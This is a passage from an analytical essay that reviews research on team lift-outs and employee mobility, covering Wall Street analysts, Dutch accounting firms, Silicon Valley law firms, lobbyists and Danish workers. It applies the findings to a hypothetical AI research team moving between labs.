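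Their emphasis on the leader's ties with senior executives is plausible. In the banks that Groysberg and colleagues studied, research directors decided how analysts spent their time, which companies they covered and how much of the budget each received. An analyst without a supportive boss could not survive. A team with direct access to such a person can get decisions quickly and ask for exceptions to the host's usual procedures, including permission to keep its own.

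The evidence for putting this factor first is weaker, because it comes from team leaders, who spend much more time with the host's executives than their teams do. A junior analyst or a salesperson might have given most of the credit to something else. Executives also make time for teams that are doing well, so good access can be a result of success. At BZW, the Drexel recruits lost their sponsor, the head of their division, within a year, and his successor turned against the project. But BZW removed the sponsor because the operation was already losing money, so his removal did not cause those earlier losses.

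In the last stage, it is up to the newcomers to prove their value again, however good their record. The boat-folding experiments give some independent support for this, because groups often ignored a better method when it came from an outsider. But the experiments don't show that every successful move passes through the same four stages in the same order. To test that, researchers would have to record the stages as they happened, in failed moves as well as successful ones, before knowing how each would turn out.

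Some of the same preparation can work for a single hire. Goldman Sachs consulted its sales and trading departments before it hired a star analyst. Those departments then built up a presence in the analyst's industry before the analyst arrived, recruiting people if necessary. Goldman's salespeople also helped new stars package their reports and used the bank's ties with institutional investors to win acceptance for their recommendations. Goldman therefore supplied the supporting team itself. If this works as well as bringing people from the old bank, then a star needs good support but doesn't need it to come from familiar colleagues.

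### What clients can see

Groysberg and colleagues cite several studies in which ranked analysts made more accurate and more frequent forecasts than unranked ones. But the money managers who vote on the rankings see only what reaches them, such as a report, a phone call or a recommendation that made money. They don't see who checked the forecast or how the analysts settled a disagreement. An analyst could keep every internal practice of her old bank and still lose her rank because the new bank had fewer salespeople.

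The teams included salespeople, which adds to the difficulty. At the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, for instance, salespeople passed the analysts' recommendations to clients and the clients' decisions back to the analysts. If a salesperson moves with the analyst, clients may keep hearing from someone they know and vote as they did before. The team would then have kept its relationships, whether or not it kept its routines. Lawyers who change firms raise the same problem, since their clients may follow them.

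The interviews give more direct evidence about routines than the rankings do. When Lehman Brothers' research department ranked first in the country in 1990, its stars praised an investment committee that helped them evaluate their research rigorously and a process that let them work across industries. From 1992, Lehman required every analyst's presentation to refer to at least two colleagues. These are repeated ways of working together, and the committee is fairly similar to Ana, Ben and Chloe's Thursday review.

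Jack Rivkin, the research director who had led the department to the top, left in 1992, and the working environment changed. Over 15 months ending in June 1995, 30 of the department's 72 analysts left, including 15 stars. Their moves could have shown whether analysts take the committee or anything like it to their new banks, but the article doesn't cover their work there. At Lehman, a later research director, Steve Hash, brought back many of the earlier practices, and the department ranked first again in 2003. Groysberg and colleagues present this as a case of good management, though they can't show that the practices caused the recovery. Still, it suggests that a source organization can restore a way of working years after many of the people who used it have left. This is easier with a committee or a rule about presentations, which a manager can announce, than with an understanding that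 nobody put into words.

Managers at Bernstein had the opposite worry, that people bring too much with them. They generally avoided recruiting from rivals because they believed that even clever young analysts would be unable to change their habits and adopt the firm's methods. Nobody tested this belief. If the managers were right, individuals can carry unwanted habits to a new firm, and a team would presumably be even harder to retrain.

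### Who gets to bring a team

The strongest analysts may also be the ones who bring teams. An analyst who wants to bring colleagues has to persuade them to quit and the new bank to hire them all. Both are easier for someone whose reputation is rising. The colleagues may be able to predict the analyst's future performance better than anyone could from a ranking. Some analysts who moved with teams might therefore have kept their rank even if they had moved alone.

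Following the same analysts before and after a move solves part of this problem. It removes any constant difference in talent, but not differences in whether analysts are improving or declining. Suppose two analysts both rank second, but one is improving and the other is declining. If the first attracts a team and the second moves alone, their ranks will diverge whether or not colleagues make any difference. Studies of Danish workers and of basketball players have since tried to deal with selection in other ways.

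Groysberg and his co-authors found that analysts' performance fell most when they gave up the most resources, and that it fell more for those who left banks with elaborate systems of their own than for those who left banks without them. This is partial evidence that movers were not merely past their peak, since that would give no particular reason for the pattern. But the pattern explains why employers matter better than it explains why teams do. Strong banks also presumably try to hire analysts who are improving, so selection could account for part of the good results among people who moved to stronger banks.

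Women made up 18% of the sample and had no significant decline after moving, according to Anand. Groysberg's main explanation is that male-dominated networks inside the banks often excluded them, so they built relationships they could keep, with clients, the companies they covered and the press. In his 2011 column for IESE Insight, *Transferable skills?*, he added that women tend to be choosier about where they move and look harder at a new employer's culture. Both explanations, portable relationships and careful choice, could apply to teams. A leader responsible for ten colleagues' jobs has good reason to investigate a host thoroughly, and some of the apparent benefit of moving together might come from that caution. The statistical warning applies here too, since far fewer women than men must have moved.

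Raffiee and Byun (2020), in *Revisiting the Portability of Performance Paradox*, looked for the same effects in American lobbying. They measured how much the new firm used a lobbyist, which is closer to that firm's point of view than a client poll. Use of lobbyists fell after a move, as performance had on Wall Street. The fall was smaller and shorter if the lobbyist kept valuable relationships, internal or external, or had skills that complemented those of the new firm. Having skills similar to the new firm's did not reduce the fall.

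This makes it less likely that the Wall Street results were peculiar to one magazine's ranking. However, Raffiee and Byun call their evidence descriptive, so it doesn't show whether the relationships caused the better results. They also found some evidence that skills and relationships can substitute for each other. A host that lacks the newcomer's skills may therefore gain less from also hiring the colleagues, because those skills would be useful to it anyway.

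## Dutch accounting firms, 1880 to 1986

The Wall Street rankings tracked people after they moved. In *Competitive Implications of Interfirm Mobility*, Wezel, Cattani and Pennings (2006) studied the firms that people left, using more than a century of data on Dutch accounting, and asked more directly than most studies whether a group takes routines with it. They found that a firm was most likely to disappear when several of its top decision makers left together and founded a new firm in the same province. They argued that such a group may copy the old firm's routines and use them to compete against it. But the old firms may have disappeared because the departing partners took clients with them.

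### A century of membership lists

Dutch accountants' associations kept lists of their members, with each accountant's name, address, education and status. Partners owned the firms, and associates worked for them. Sorting the lists by firm shows how large each firm was, who left it and where they went next. *Long-Term Concentration in the Dutch Audit Market* (1995) used the lists to measure the size of every Dutch audit firm at two-year intervals from the late nineteenth century onwards. *Organizational turnover as endogenous precursor of industry dynamics and organizational dissolution* (Cattani, Pennings and Wezel, 2002) traced 1,920 firms between 1880 and 1986, with 17,491 yearly records, or about nine per firm.

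Unlike interviews, the lists don't depend on what people remember or how they explain their success. But the observations were usually two years apart, and occasionally five, so two partners who left for the same firm a year apart could look as though they had left together.

Dissolution is also a rough measure of failure. Cattani and colleagues could not observe bankruptcies, so they counted a firm as dissolved when it left the market for any reason, including a merger or a purchase by another firm. A partnership bought by a larger rival on generous terms would count as dissolved even if its accountants carried on exactly as before under a new name. For anyone interested in routines, such a sale is close to the opposite of a failure. The problem is probably worst in the later years, since *Long-Term Concentration in the Dutch Audit Market* lists mergers among the possible reasons a few firms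 came to hold much more of the market.

### From a departure to a copy

An associate may know how to check a ledger, but the partners decide which clients to accept, how closely to supervise an audit and whom to promote. Repeated patterns in these decisions are called higher-order routines because they shape how the rest of the firm works. Cattani and colleagues cite Nelson and Winter's warning that some of a firm's important knowledge may be stored only in one member's memory. A partner who leaves for a competitor could therefore break a routine at the old firm and help start it at the new one.

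Partners who leave together should be better able to transfer a routine to another firm than a partner who leaves alone, because each partner knows only part of the routine and a group brings more of it.

Accountants who leave a firm should also find it easier to transfer its routines to a new firm than to an established one. An established firm already has a way of supervising audits and choosing partners, and people who have done well under it. Founders have no existing routines to displace, and they can choose their associates, their clients and how to divide the profits.

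However, copying a routine harms the original firm only when the copy competes for the same clients and recruits. A firm in Groningen loses nothing if somebody in Maastricht supervises audits in the same way. Most Dutch accounting firms were small and found both clients and recruits nearby, so Cattani and colleagues treated the country's 11 provinces as separate local markets. They acknowledged that provincial borders are a crude way to define a market, since an accountant might move a few miles and end up in another province, or move a long way and stay in the same one.

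Together, these steps imply that the source firm should be in most danger when a group leaves to found a new firm in the same province. Wezel and colleagues found the highest risk for this combination.

### How much the risk rose

The 2002 paper estimates the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a firm still in business will disappear in the next short period. A firm's hazard rate rose by about 22% when five accountants left, and by about 19% when five left to join or found another firm in the same province. Moves to other provinces also raised the rate, but by significantly less.

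The model uses the logarithm of the number of leavers, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the 19% (from five to the power of 0.11) compares a firm that lost five people with a firm that lost one. If 10 out of 100 firms would normally disappear within a few years of losing one accountant to a local competitor, about 12 out of 100 similar firms that each lost five would do so. That is a modest difference for such a large loss, perhaps partly because only a fairly large firm can lose five accountants and still exist, and Cattani and colleagues thought that large firms coped better with departures.

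Losing partners mattered more than losing associates. For moves within the province, the coefficient was 0.081 for partners and 0.038 for associates. By the same calculation, losing five partners instead of one would raise the risk by about 14%, and losing five associates instead of one would raise it by about 6%. The estimate for associates was only marginally significant, and associates who moved to another province made no detectable difference.

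A firm's risk rose significantly if any of its accountants left to start a firm in the same province. A start-up in another province had only a marginally significant effect, and not in the direction Cattani and colleagues had expected.

The 2002 paper counted leavers without distinguishing those who left together from those who left separately. Five accountants who went to five different local firms counted the same as five who went to one. The paper also used logarithms, on the assumption that the first departure disrupts a partnership most and each further one does less damage. Wezel and colleagues separated individual from collective moves, and so came much closer to addressing whether a group takes something that its members would not take if they left individually.

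### Routines or clients

The lists show that people moved and that firms disappeared. Copied routines are one explanation for the connection between the two, but nobody observed the routines themselves.

The loss of clients is the obvious alternative explanation. Cattani and colleagues themselves used it to explain why local moves did more harm, arguing that an accountant often becomes a client's confidant and that the client can easily follow the accountant to another firm nearby. *Social Capital of Organization* (Pennings and Lee, 1998) points out that an audit client has ties to both the firm and the individual auditor, so an auditor who leaves loses only part of this network. It adds that large companies rarely changed audit firms, whereas smaller ones may have done so often. *Human capital, social capital, and firm dissolution* (Pennings, Lee and van Witteloostuijn, 1998) found that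 client ties strongly predicted which Dutch accounting firms would dissolve, as did the professionals' education and experience.

The client explanation predicts almost everything that the routine explanation does. Losing partners should hurt a firm more than losing associates, because partners know more clients. Nearby moves should hurt more than distant ones, because clients prefer to stay local. A group knows more clients than one person and can serve clients too large for a lone accountant. Founders need clients at once because their new firm has none, and partners who are confident their clients will follow are presumably the most willing to found one. A group that starts a firm across town should therefore do the most damage to the old firm, even if it runs the new one in a completely different way.

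Comparing group departures with individual ones would be most informative about routines if the number of leavers were the same. If five partners who leave for one firm do more damage to their old firm than five similar partners who leave for five different local firms, the number of clients each partner knows can't by itself explain the difference. But a few large clients that need a whole team could still account for it.

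In the 2002 results, departures to another province still raised the risk, even though those accountants could seldom have taken many local clients with them. The source firm must therefore have lost something besides clients, plausibly because its routines were disrupted. This doesn't show that the routines transferred to the new firm, since the same disruption would have followed if the accountants had retired.

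The other result is that the coefficient for the general effect of losing people, wherever they went, fell from 0.126 to 0.047 once the model accounted for moves to competitors and new firms. Disruption at the original firm can't easily explain this drop, because a departure leaves the same gap whether the person retires or joins a rival. Competition therefore seems to account for much of the harm, but the result doesn't show whether competitors gained a routine, a list of clients or just some good accountants.

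Raffiee (2017) similarly distinguishes between a firm losing a resource and a rival gaining it, and notes that it had been hard to establish whether clients follow the people who leave. Lobbying records allow a more direct test. In a summary for BusinessDay, Raffiee describes more than 1,800 American lobbyists who switched firms between 1998 and 2014, and about 18,000 clients who had to decide whether to follow them. The decision depended partly on how long the client had worked with the lobbyist and with the firm. The Dutch membership lists include accountants but not their clients, so they aren't enough on their own for the same test.

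Advertising offers some evidence on the other side. Bermiss and Murmann (2015), in *Who matters more?*, studied New York advertising firms from 1924 to 1996 and found that losing any top executive damaged a firm, but losing one who ran internal processes did more damage. If only clients mattered, losing the executives who dealt with them should have been worse. They also found that losing executives from different functions at the same time did more damage than losing several from the same function. This fits the idea that routines depend on links between people who do different jobs.

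This is still not evidence that an executive's new firm copied the old firm's routines. Bermiss and Murmann's explanation is that internal jobs rely on firm-specific knowledge. An executive's departure could therefore wreck a routine at the old firm without giving the new one anything it could use.

### Contracts, quarrels and failing firms

Comparing departures over time may offer a better test. Pennings and Lee report that partnership agreements typically bar partners from taking clients with them, and that such clauses became standard after the Second World War. If local group departures did damage because clients left too, they should have become less harmful as the clauses spread. If the damage came from the transfer of routines, the clauses should have made little difference, because a contract can stop a partner from serving an old client but can hardly stop him from supervising an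 audit in the way he is used to. The comparison would be imperfect, because laws passed in 1970 and 1983 obliged many more companies to publish audited accounts, so the later firms also had more work to share.

A firm's decline could also cause the departures, since accountants are better placed than most employees to see failure coming. Cattani and colleagues tried to deal with this by relating each firm's risk of failure to departures in the previous period, usually at least two years earlier. That should rule out last-minute departures, but not those prompted by a slow decline that the partners noticed several years ahead.

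A group departure may also result from a quarrel. *Faraway yet so close* (Pennings and Wezel, 2010) treats moves as changes in the make-up of management teams, which can upset the way a firm's leaders have settled their conflicts or bring in new ideas. Half of a partnership might leave because the truce between partners, in Nelson and Winter's sense, had already collapsed. The remaining partners could then fail for the same reason, whatever those who left did next.

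Cattani and colleagues argue that departures harm a firm both directly, by disrupting its routines, and indirectly, by passing skills and client relationships to competitors. Wezel and colleagues put more weight on copying, but they wrote only that losing key members to competitors "may amount to" it. Their caution is justified. The evidence that group departures endanger a nearby source firm is fairly strong, but the evidence that the leavers rebuilt its routines is much weaker, because they could have done the same damage without rebuilding anything.

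### Joining an organization that already exists

In the Dutch study, spin-offs posed the greatest danger to the source firm. The danger was lower when a group moved to an established accounting firm, which is the closest equivalent to a lift-out.

*Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar contrast in American legal services, based on Census data that link employees to employers. High earners were less likely to leave than low earners, but those who left were more likely to start a firm. Founders did more damage to their old firm than people who moved to established firms, even after allowing for observable differences in employee quality. Campbell and colleagues thought that founders took skills, supporting assets and business opportunities with them. The result makes it less likely that the new-firm effect was peculiar to the Netherlands,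 though loyal clients could explain it in both law and accounting.

If copying is part of the explanation, the new-firm condition is discouraging for a team that joins an established lab. If Ana, Ben and Chloe founded a company, they could make the Thursday review a rule from the first day, and everyone they hired would learn it as the normal way to work. At an established lab, they would find an existing review procedure, managers who had designed it, and colleagues who wanted to know why three newcomers should be exempt. Other research has found similar patterns. Founders of Silicon Valley law firms copied practices from their former employers, and complex technical knowledge flowed to start-ups in particular.

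But new firms are not always better for the people who move. On Wall Street, analysts hired to start a new activity had the most lasting declines in performance, apparently because they had so little to build on. Accountants had less to lose, since setting up a firm took little capital. *Auditor human capital and audit firm survival* (2004), which followed 1,693 new Dutch audit firms, found that those whose founders had more experience survived better. That advantage could come from routines, clients or competence, all of which founders could bring with them. Ben can't bring the computers he uses for reruns. A team that needs a lot of computing time may have to choose between setting its own rules at a new company that can afford few experiments and running many experiments under an established lab's rules.

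A host lab could give the team its own budget and the right to decide how it reviews results. This would give the team some of a founder's freedom inside an established organization, at least as long as the host's managers kept the agreement. But the team would still depend on the host's computers and have to follow its rules on security and publication. Its members couldn't vote to change these arrangements, as the partners of a new accounting firm could change theirs.

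## Silicon Valley law firms and partners who move in groups

The Dutch lists record which accountants left a firm and whether the firm later disappeared, but not how the leavers worked afterwards. American law directories contain a little more, including each lawyer's rank and each firm's areas of practice, so a researcher can look for resemblances between a new law firm and the one its founders came from.

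### Parent firms and their offspring

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used a yearly directory to follow every law partnership in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. The number of partnerships grew from six to 209 over that period, and 513 existed at some point. Phillips treated an older local firm as the parent of a new one if a founder of the new firm had worked there within the previous three years. By this test, 137 firms (27%) had a local parent. He counted a firm as failed when it vanished from the directory or shrank to one lawyer, so a firm bought by a larger rival could count as a failure, as in the Dutch data.

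About 8% of firms failed in an average year. When a lawyer left to found a new firm, the old firm's failure rate more than quadrupled. The estimates imply that the rate then fell slowly, to about two and a half times its normal level after five years and one and a half times after ten. The analysis controlled for other departures at the same rank, so the loss of a lawyer at that rank can't by itself explain the whole increase.

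The parent firm's risk of failure depended heavily on the founder's old rank. It rose most clearly when the founder had been a name partner, one of the usually most powerful partners whose surnames are in the firm's name. The effect for other partners was only marginally significant. For associates, the effect depended on the parent's size. The smallest firms were less likely to fail after an associate left to start a firm, perhaps because the two firms then helped each other.

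In their first six years, new firms with a parent firm failed about 38% less often than firms whose founders had no local experience, but they had no detectable advantage after that. Among the firms with a parent, those founded by former name partners failed at less than half the rate of those founded by former associates.

As in the Dutch study, clients could explain most of this, since name partners usually look after the most important ones. The parent was also more likely to fail when the new firm did similar work. Its failure rate was about one and a half times the normal level if the new firm practised in up to a quarter of its fields, and about seven times the normal level if the new firm practised in more than half of them. Phillips had no reliable data on clients and acknowledged that he could not easily separate the effects of routines from those of resources.

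Firms whose founders came from two or more firms failed more than twice as often as those whose founders came from one. This is harder to explain by clients, since founders from several firms should know more clients between them. Phillips argued that such founders have to negotiate between different models of how a firm should work. If he is right, an AI lab that builds a team by hiring from two competitors may find that the new hires disagree about methods. However, only 19 offspring had more than one parent, and the difference was marginally significant. Founders from different firms probably also know each other less well, which could cause trouble even if their old firms worked in the same way.

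He also found that offspring of failed firms were more than twice as likely to fail, and he thought their founders might have brought bad routines. They might equally have brought fewer clients. Coming from a large parent firm helped lower-ranked founders but not former name partners. He thought this was because senior people are more attached to a big firm's procedures, which can be a burden in a small one.

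As in the Netherlands, the old firm's decline might have prompted the departure. To check, he estimated each firm's risk of failure from features such as its size and age, then tested whether high-risk firms produced more offspring. He found no significant link, but the estimate was positive and fairly imprecise, so it doesn't rule one out.

### A pattern that founders may not have meant to copy

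Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, came closer to observing a practice. He asked whether women's chances in a new firm depended on the position women had held at the founders' old firm. He studied 134 offspring firms founded from 1963 onwards, the period when local firms began to employ women as associates. By 1996, 18 of the 134 had a woman partner.

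For each parent firm, he calculated the share of its life, up to the founder's departure, in which it had at least one woman partner, and did the same for women associates. A firm would score 0.25 if the founder left in its twentieth year and its only woman partner held that position from the fifth year to the tenth, even if the founder joined in the fifteenth year and never worked with her. In about a quarter of the sample, the parent had women partners before the founder arrived but none during the founder's time there.

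Founders were more likely to make a woman partner if their old firm had a long history of women partners. Among founders whose old firms had similar histories of women partners, those from firms with a long history of women associates were less likely to do so. Firms whose founders came from a firm that had never employed women lawyers did not differ detectably from firms with no local parent. So a woman had better prospects with founders whose old firm had employed no women lawyers than with founders whose old firm had employed women lawyers for years without promoting any.

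Loyal clients are a poor explanation for this pattern, because they can keep a new firm in business but have little say in whom it promotes. Some clients may have preferred to deal with men, and founders in certain fields may have brought more of those clients with them. Phillips partly accounted for this by controlling for practice areas.

A founder's own preferences are a more serious alternative explanation. Lawyers who are happy to see women in charge may choose to work at firms that have women partners, then promote women when they start their own. There was some evidence for this, since founders who had joined a firm that already had women partners were more likely to promote one later. But the parent firm's history still mattered after controlling for this. Years spent working alongside women partners had no clear effect of their own in the main analysis, which suggests that something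 besides personal acquaintance linked the old firm to the new one.

Phillips proposed that founders copy ordinary management routines without noticing how they affect women. For example, a firm may offer generous parental leave but treat taking it as a sign of weaker commitment when choosing partners. A founder who admires the policy might copy both the leave and the habit of holding it against people who use it. The new firm would then attract women associates but unintentionally promote few of them. Rules about travel or years before promotion could have a similar effect. Most founders of young firms are focused on keeping them open, so they tend to use whatever worked before.

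This is good evidence that people can take unwritten habits to a new organization, including habits they never chose to take. The evidence is indirect, because the directories show who became a partner but not how firms decided. He did not identify which routines founders copied, and he could not tell how many founders copied them knowingly. Some may simply have shared their old firm's low opinion of women as leaders. The link to the parent's history of women partners was weaker when the new firm had a very different ratio of associates to partners, a basic feature of how a law firm organizes work. This supports the idea that routines were involved, though he found no significant weakening of the link to the parent's history of women associates.

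The small number of promotions also limits what the data can show. Statisticians often suggest around ten events per variable in a model of this kind, and Phillips had 18 events and more than 30 variables, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. The pattern doesn't rest entirely on those 18 cases, because a comparison that included firms without local parents gave similar results from 421 firms, about 50 of which had a woman partner.

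The parent firm's history affected former associates roughly three times as strongly as former partners. An associate has usually seen only one firm from the inside and has never sat in on partners' debates about the alternatives. Partners often leave because they want to do something differently. Craig Johnson left Wilson Sonsini, Silicon Valley's leading law firm, partly to organize work and share profits in another way at his Venture Law Group. His clients reportedly noticed no change in how they dealt with him.

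This is hard to reconcile with the 2002 results, in which firms founded by name partners resembled their parent firms more closely than other offspring did, in both their fields of law and their ratio of associates to partners. Perhaps senior founders copy these features because their clients expect them, while junior founders copy the treatment of staff because they know no other way. If so, seniority affects which habits people bring as well as how many. A host that hires a team's leaders may find that they bring considered views about what was wrong with the old lab, while the junior members continue its habits out of inexperience.

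Ana, Ben and Chloe's review may include a habit they haven't noticed. They check every surprising result but not the unsurprising ones, so a software mistake that happens to produce the expected number gets through. They may never have discussed this, and they would probably describe their routine to a new employer as careful checking. They could still take the habit with them, and new colleagues who learned the review from them would also leave unsurprising results unchecked.

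### Partners who join an existing firm

Most lawyers who move, known in the profession as laterals, join a firm that already exists. The Dutch study suggested that routines from a previous firm are harder to copy there. The profession has much better data on whether laterals stay than on how they work.

ABA Journal's *Where are they now?* reports an analysis by ALM, a legal publisher, which found that 47% of 1,130 partners hired by 100 highly profitable firms left within five years. The share was 28% at the most profitable tenth of these firms and 59% at the least profitable tenth. A partner who leaves before five years is usually a bad investment, because a new partner takes two or three years to get up to speed and the firm takes about as long to recover its costs.

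The contrast between strong and weak firms recalls Wall Street, where star analysts did worst after moving to weaker banks. But departures from a law firm are an imperfect measure of performance, because a successful partner may leave for a better offer and an unsuccessful one may stay for lack of offers. Most of the star analysts also left their new bank within five years, so a loss of 47% isn't extraordinary for people competitors are eager to hire. We also don't know from this figure how many would have left their old firms over the same period.

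More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell data, software or advice to law firms:

- SurePoint's *2025 State of the Legal Industry* (2026) puts retention after three years at 76% for lateral partners and 52% for lateral associates. These are averages for people whom the 200 highest-grossing American firms hired between 2015 and 2022. SurePoint is a vendor of software and data.
- SurePoint's *ROI or Exit* gives a five-year success rate of 66% for lateral partners at the top 200 firms, with individual firms ranging from about 33% to 100%.
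- Savitzky, in *Cracking the Code on Lateral Partner Integration*, also writing for SurePoint, summarizes a 2025 survey by two consultancies and puts the loss within five years at over 40%.
- Nelson, in *Law Firm Growth*, cites the consultancy Decipher, which says that nearly half of laterals leave within five years and that 62% bring in less money than they predicted when the firm hired them.

The five-year losses therefore range from about a third to nearly a half. Some of the spread must arise because the sources cover different firms and years. Commercial interests matter too, since a consultancy that sells help with lateral hiring benefits when firms believe it often fails. The figures don't show a clear trend since the ALM analysis, because nobody measured the same firms in the same way at both times.

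Recruiters disagree with some of their clients about how to evaluate hires. Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Winning the Talent Tournament* favors retention over surveys of whether a hire "succeeded", because the answer depends on whom the surveyor asks and when. It adds that a partner's client list is a poor guide unless the new firm can recreate the conditions in which the partner won those clients. Retention and surveys both fail to show whether routines transferred, since a partner could stay for 20 years after dropping every habit of her old firm within a month.

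No public data appear to compare retention between partners who moved as a group and partners who moved alone. In LawVision's *Inside the Group Mind*, a recruiter with more than two decades of experience writes that groups bring stronger client continuity and more collective loyalty. That may be right, but it is the judgment of someone who is paid to move lawyers. Loyalty to the group could also worsen retention at the new firm, because the partners could leave together again.

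The nearest substitute is data on mergers, in which all of a smaller firm's lawyers join a larger one. According to SurePoint, 63% of the lawyers who moved in 2022 mergers were still at the combined firm about three years later. The rate for lateral partners was 76%, but the merger figure includes associates, who leave much more often. If half the lawyers in a merger were partners and half were associates, the three-year rates for individual laterals would imply 64% retention at the top 200 firms and about 58% at smaller ones. The observed 63% falls between the two, so it gives no clear evidence that arriving with colleagues affects how long people stay. A merger is also a poor model of a lift-out, since many of the lawyers may have had no say in it.

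### When the client follows

Even good retention data for groups would not show whether a team had brought its routines or its clients. American lobbying records can help with the question about clients, because the law requires lobbying firms to report which lobbyists worked for which clients.

*Employee Mobility and Interfirm Relationship Transfer* (Raffiee, 2017) examined 2,145 moves by lobbyists between firms. It counted a client as following if the client hired the lobbyist's new firm in the next half-year and had never used that firm before. Only 14% of clients followed, and 58% of the moves brought no clients at all. More than 80% of the clients that followed stayed with the new firm for at least a year, so most were not just finishing an old assignment.

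Each additional half-year that a client had worked with a lobbyist raised the chance that it would follow the lobbyist by 1.8 percentage points, while each additional half-year with the firm lowered it by about 1 point. Measuring only the client's time with the firm would obscure these opposing effects, because that time usually includes time with a particular person there.

Each additional lobbyist who worked for a client made the client 2.5 percentage points less likely to follow one who left the firm, and the effect was stronger when the team consisted of specialists. A client whose tax expert leaves may doubt that she can do the whole job without the health expert and the former Senate aide who stayed behind.

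A group move removes much of this protection, since the team can in effect take its relationship with the client to the new firm. When lobbyists who shared a client left together, the client was much more likely to go with them. Raffiee's coefficients imply an increase of about 8 points for each additional colleague who moved. Colleagues who moved at the same time but had not worked for that client made no such difference.

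He could not assign lobbyists to clients at random, so a good personal match might explain both why a client worked with a lobbyist for years and why it followed her. But his main results held when he compared different clients of the same lobbyist in the same move. That comparison rules out explanations based on the lobbyist or her new employer, including her political connections. Answers from law firm clients are broadly consistent with his figures. In BTI Consulting's *Clients Unload About Lateral Partners*, 11% said they would follow their partner anywhere, and another 10% said they were likely to follow.

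Raffiee pointed out that earlier research, such as the Dutch accounting study, had often attributed the effects of moving together to shared skills and routines without having data on clients. His results show that a group can bring more business than its members would bring separately, but not that the routines stayed behind. Departing clients could explain much of the fourfold rise in the risk to parent firms in Silicon Valley, but hardly the promotion of women there, so the promotion study is more useful for understanding routines, despite its small numbers.

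### Who plays the client's part in research

A research team at an AI company doesn't usually have clients who can take their business elsewhere. The nearest equivalent is whoever relies on its findings and pays for more of them. Suppose the managers of a chatbot wait for Ana, Ben and Chloe's review before they release a new version. Even if those managers trust the team completely, they can't follow it to a competitor, because they and everyone who builds the chatbot work for the source. The team would have to find people at the host who want its results, and those people may already rely on somebody else.

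Outside collaborators have more freedom. A university researcher who has worked with Ana for six years, and with nobody else at her company, resembles the client most likely to follow a departing partner, but one who knows five people there and needs access to the company's models has good reasons to stay. Funders can play a similar part in universities, where a grant may move with the scientist who won it. Readers hardly have to choose, since they can follow Ana's papers wherever she works.

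If a lab team does well after moving without any of its internal users, those users can't explain its success. Its results would therefore be better evidence of portable skill or routines than a lawyer's revenue, which may come from clients who followed the lawyer. The team's reputation among readers is weaker evidence than its results, because readers may keep citing familiar names after the team has changed its methods, much as money managers may keep voting for an analyst they know.

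Arriving without a client is mainly a disadvantage for the research agenda. Lawyers who bring a large client have a strong argument against a host that wants them to do something else, because the client will pay for the same kind of work as before. Ana, Ben and Chloe would leave the demand for their work behind at their old company, so they would have to persuade the host's managers that it matters whether a chatbot admits ignorance.

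## Colleagues who move together: Danish workers and basketball players

Unlike lawyers and accountants, most employees have no clients to take with them when they change jobs. Studies of Danish workers and American basketball players therefore show more clearly what colleagues are worth to each other. The basketball research also covers the players already on the team that the newcomers join.

### A premium for arriving together

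*Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms* (Marx and Timmermans, 2017) combined fieldwork with data on all nongovernmental workers in Denmark. Earlier studies of colleagues who change employers together had mostly looked at elite workers in particular industries. Marx and Timmermans found that people who moved together earned 5.5% more than people who moved independently.

Two people can join the same new employer by coincidence. According to *Ships and Relation-ships*, a doctoral thesis on the shipping industry (Nowinska, 2018), Marx and Timmermans removed 85% of the coincidental cases by requiring both people to move in the same month. They also dropped firms with more than 100 employees, where such coincidences are more likely.

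These filters also exclude some real team moves. For example, three colleagues may plan a move together but arrive over half a year because their notice periods differ. A result that holds among small firms is also less informative about a host with thousands of employees. Still, joint moves are not rare. *Good Girls Go to Heaven, but Not Together* (Nowinska, 2018) cites a population study in which 10–11% of job changes involved more than one person.

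Marx and Timmermans describe the premium as the anticipated value of comobility. It reflects what employers were willing to pay for people who came together, not necessarily what those people turned out to be worth. Employers can badly misjudge that worth, as County NatWest and BZW did when they hired from Drexel.

### Shared skill and other explanations

Marx and Timmermans argue that colleagues can look for work as a unit and bring skills they hold jointly. An employer would then pay extra because the pair can already do things together that two strangers would have to learn. The premium was higher for people whose skills were related but not identical, which fits this explanation. Ana, Ben and Chloe do different parts of one review, so they have more to coordinate than three people who all did Ana's part, and each gains from knowing how the other two work.

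Bargaining power could also raise the pay of people who move together. Nowinska lists it among the possible mechanisms and notes that it applies only when colleagues move at the same time. Two people who negotiate together can threaten to turn the job down together, so a firm that urgently needs both may pay more. But if bargaining were the whole explanation, people with identical skills should gain the most, because moving together stops an employer from using one as a substitute for the other. The higher premium for people with different skills suggests that something else contributes, though it doesn't rule out bargaining.

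Colleagues can raise each other's pay even without working together again. *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, which also uses Danish records, found that when firms employing a worker's former colleagues needed more staff, the worker became more likely to change jobs and more likely to get a raise. This was apparently because the former colleagues passed on news of openings. Job changes required a larger increase in demand than raises did. The effects on earnings were concentrated in the more skilled half of the workforce, whereas Marx and Timmermans found the comobility premium across a wide range of occupations, so news about jobs is unlikely to explain the whole premium.

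A referral gives the employer information too. If Ana tells her new boss that Ben is careful, the boss has less reason to offer him a low starting salary to guard against a mistake. In a model that Vejlin helped to estimate, a firm's first signal about a worker's productivity was 14.5% less noisy when the worker came through a referral, and average wages would be 3.9% lower without referrals. The wage figure describes a whole labour market, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.5%, but it shows that referrals could plausibly have an effect of about this size.

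Marx and Timmermans found that referrals did not drive the premium. They also ruled out two kinds of hiring that could have produced it. A firm that badly wants Ana might agree to overpay Ben as a condition of hiring her. Or a firm in a hurry to expand might pay everyone generously and hire so many people that several came from the same place.

### Why joint movers differ from solo movers

The most general difficulty is selection, meaning that people who move together differ from people who move alone even before they change employers. This can produce a pay premium for joint movers even if moving with a colleague has no effect on pay. Suppose that highly regarded workers earn 110 at any new employer and everyone else earns 100, whether or not they move with a colleague. If 80% of joint movers are highly regarded but only 30% of solo movers are, joint movers will earn 108 on average and solo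 movers 103, a gap of almost 5%.

Marx and Timmermans found that the premium persisted after several standard corrections. One is matching, which compares joint movers with solo movers who looked similar beforehand. Researchers can match people only on what the records contain, such as age or previous pay, so matching misses any unrecorded traits that an employer would notice at an interview.

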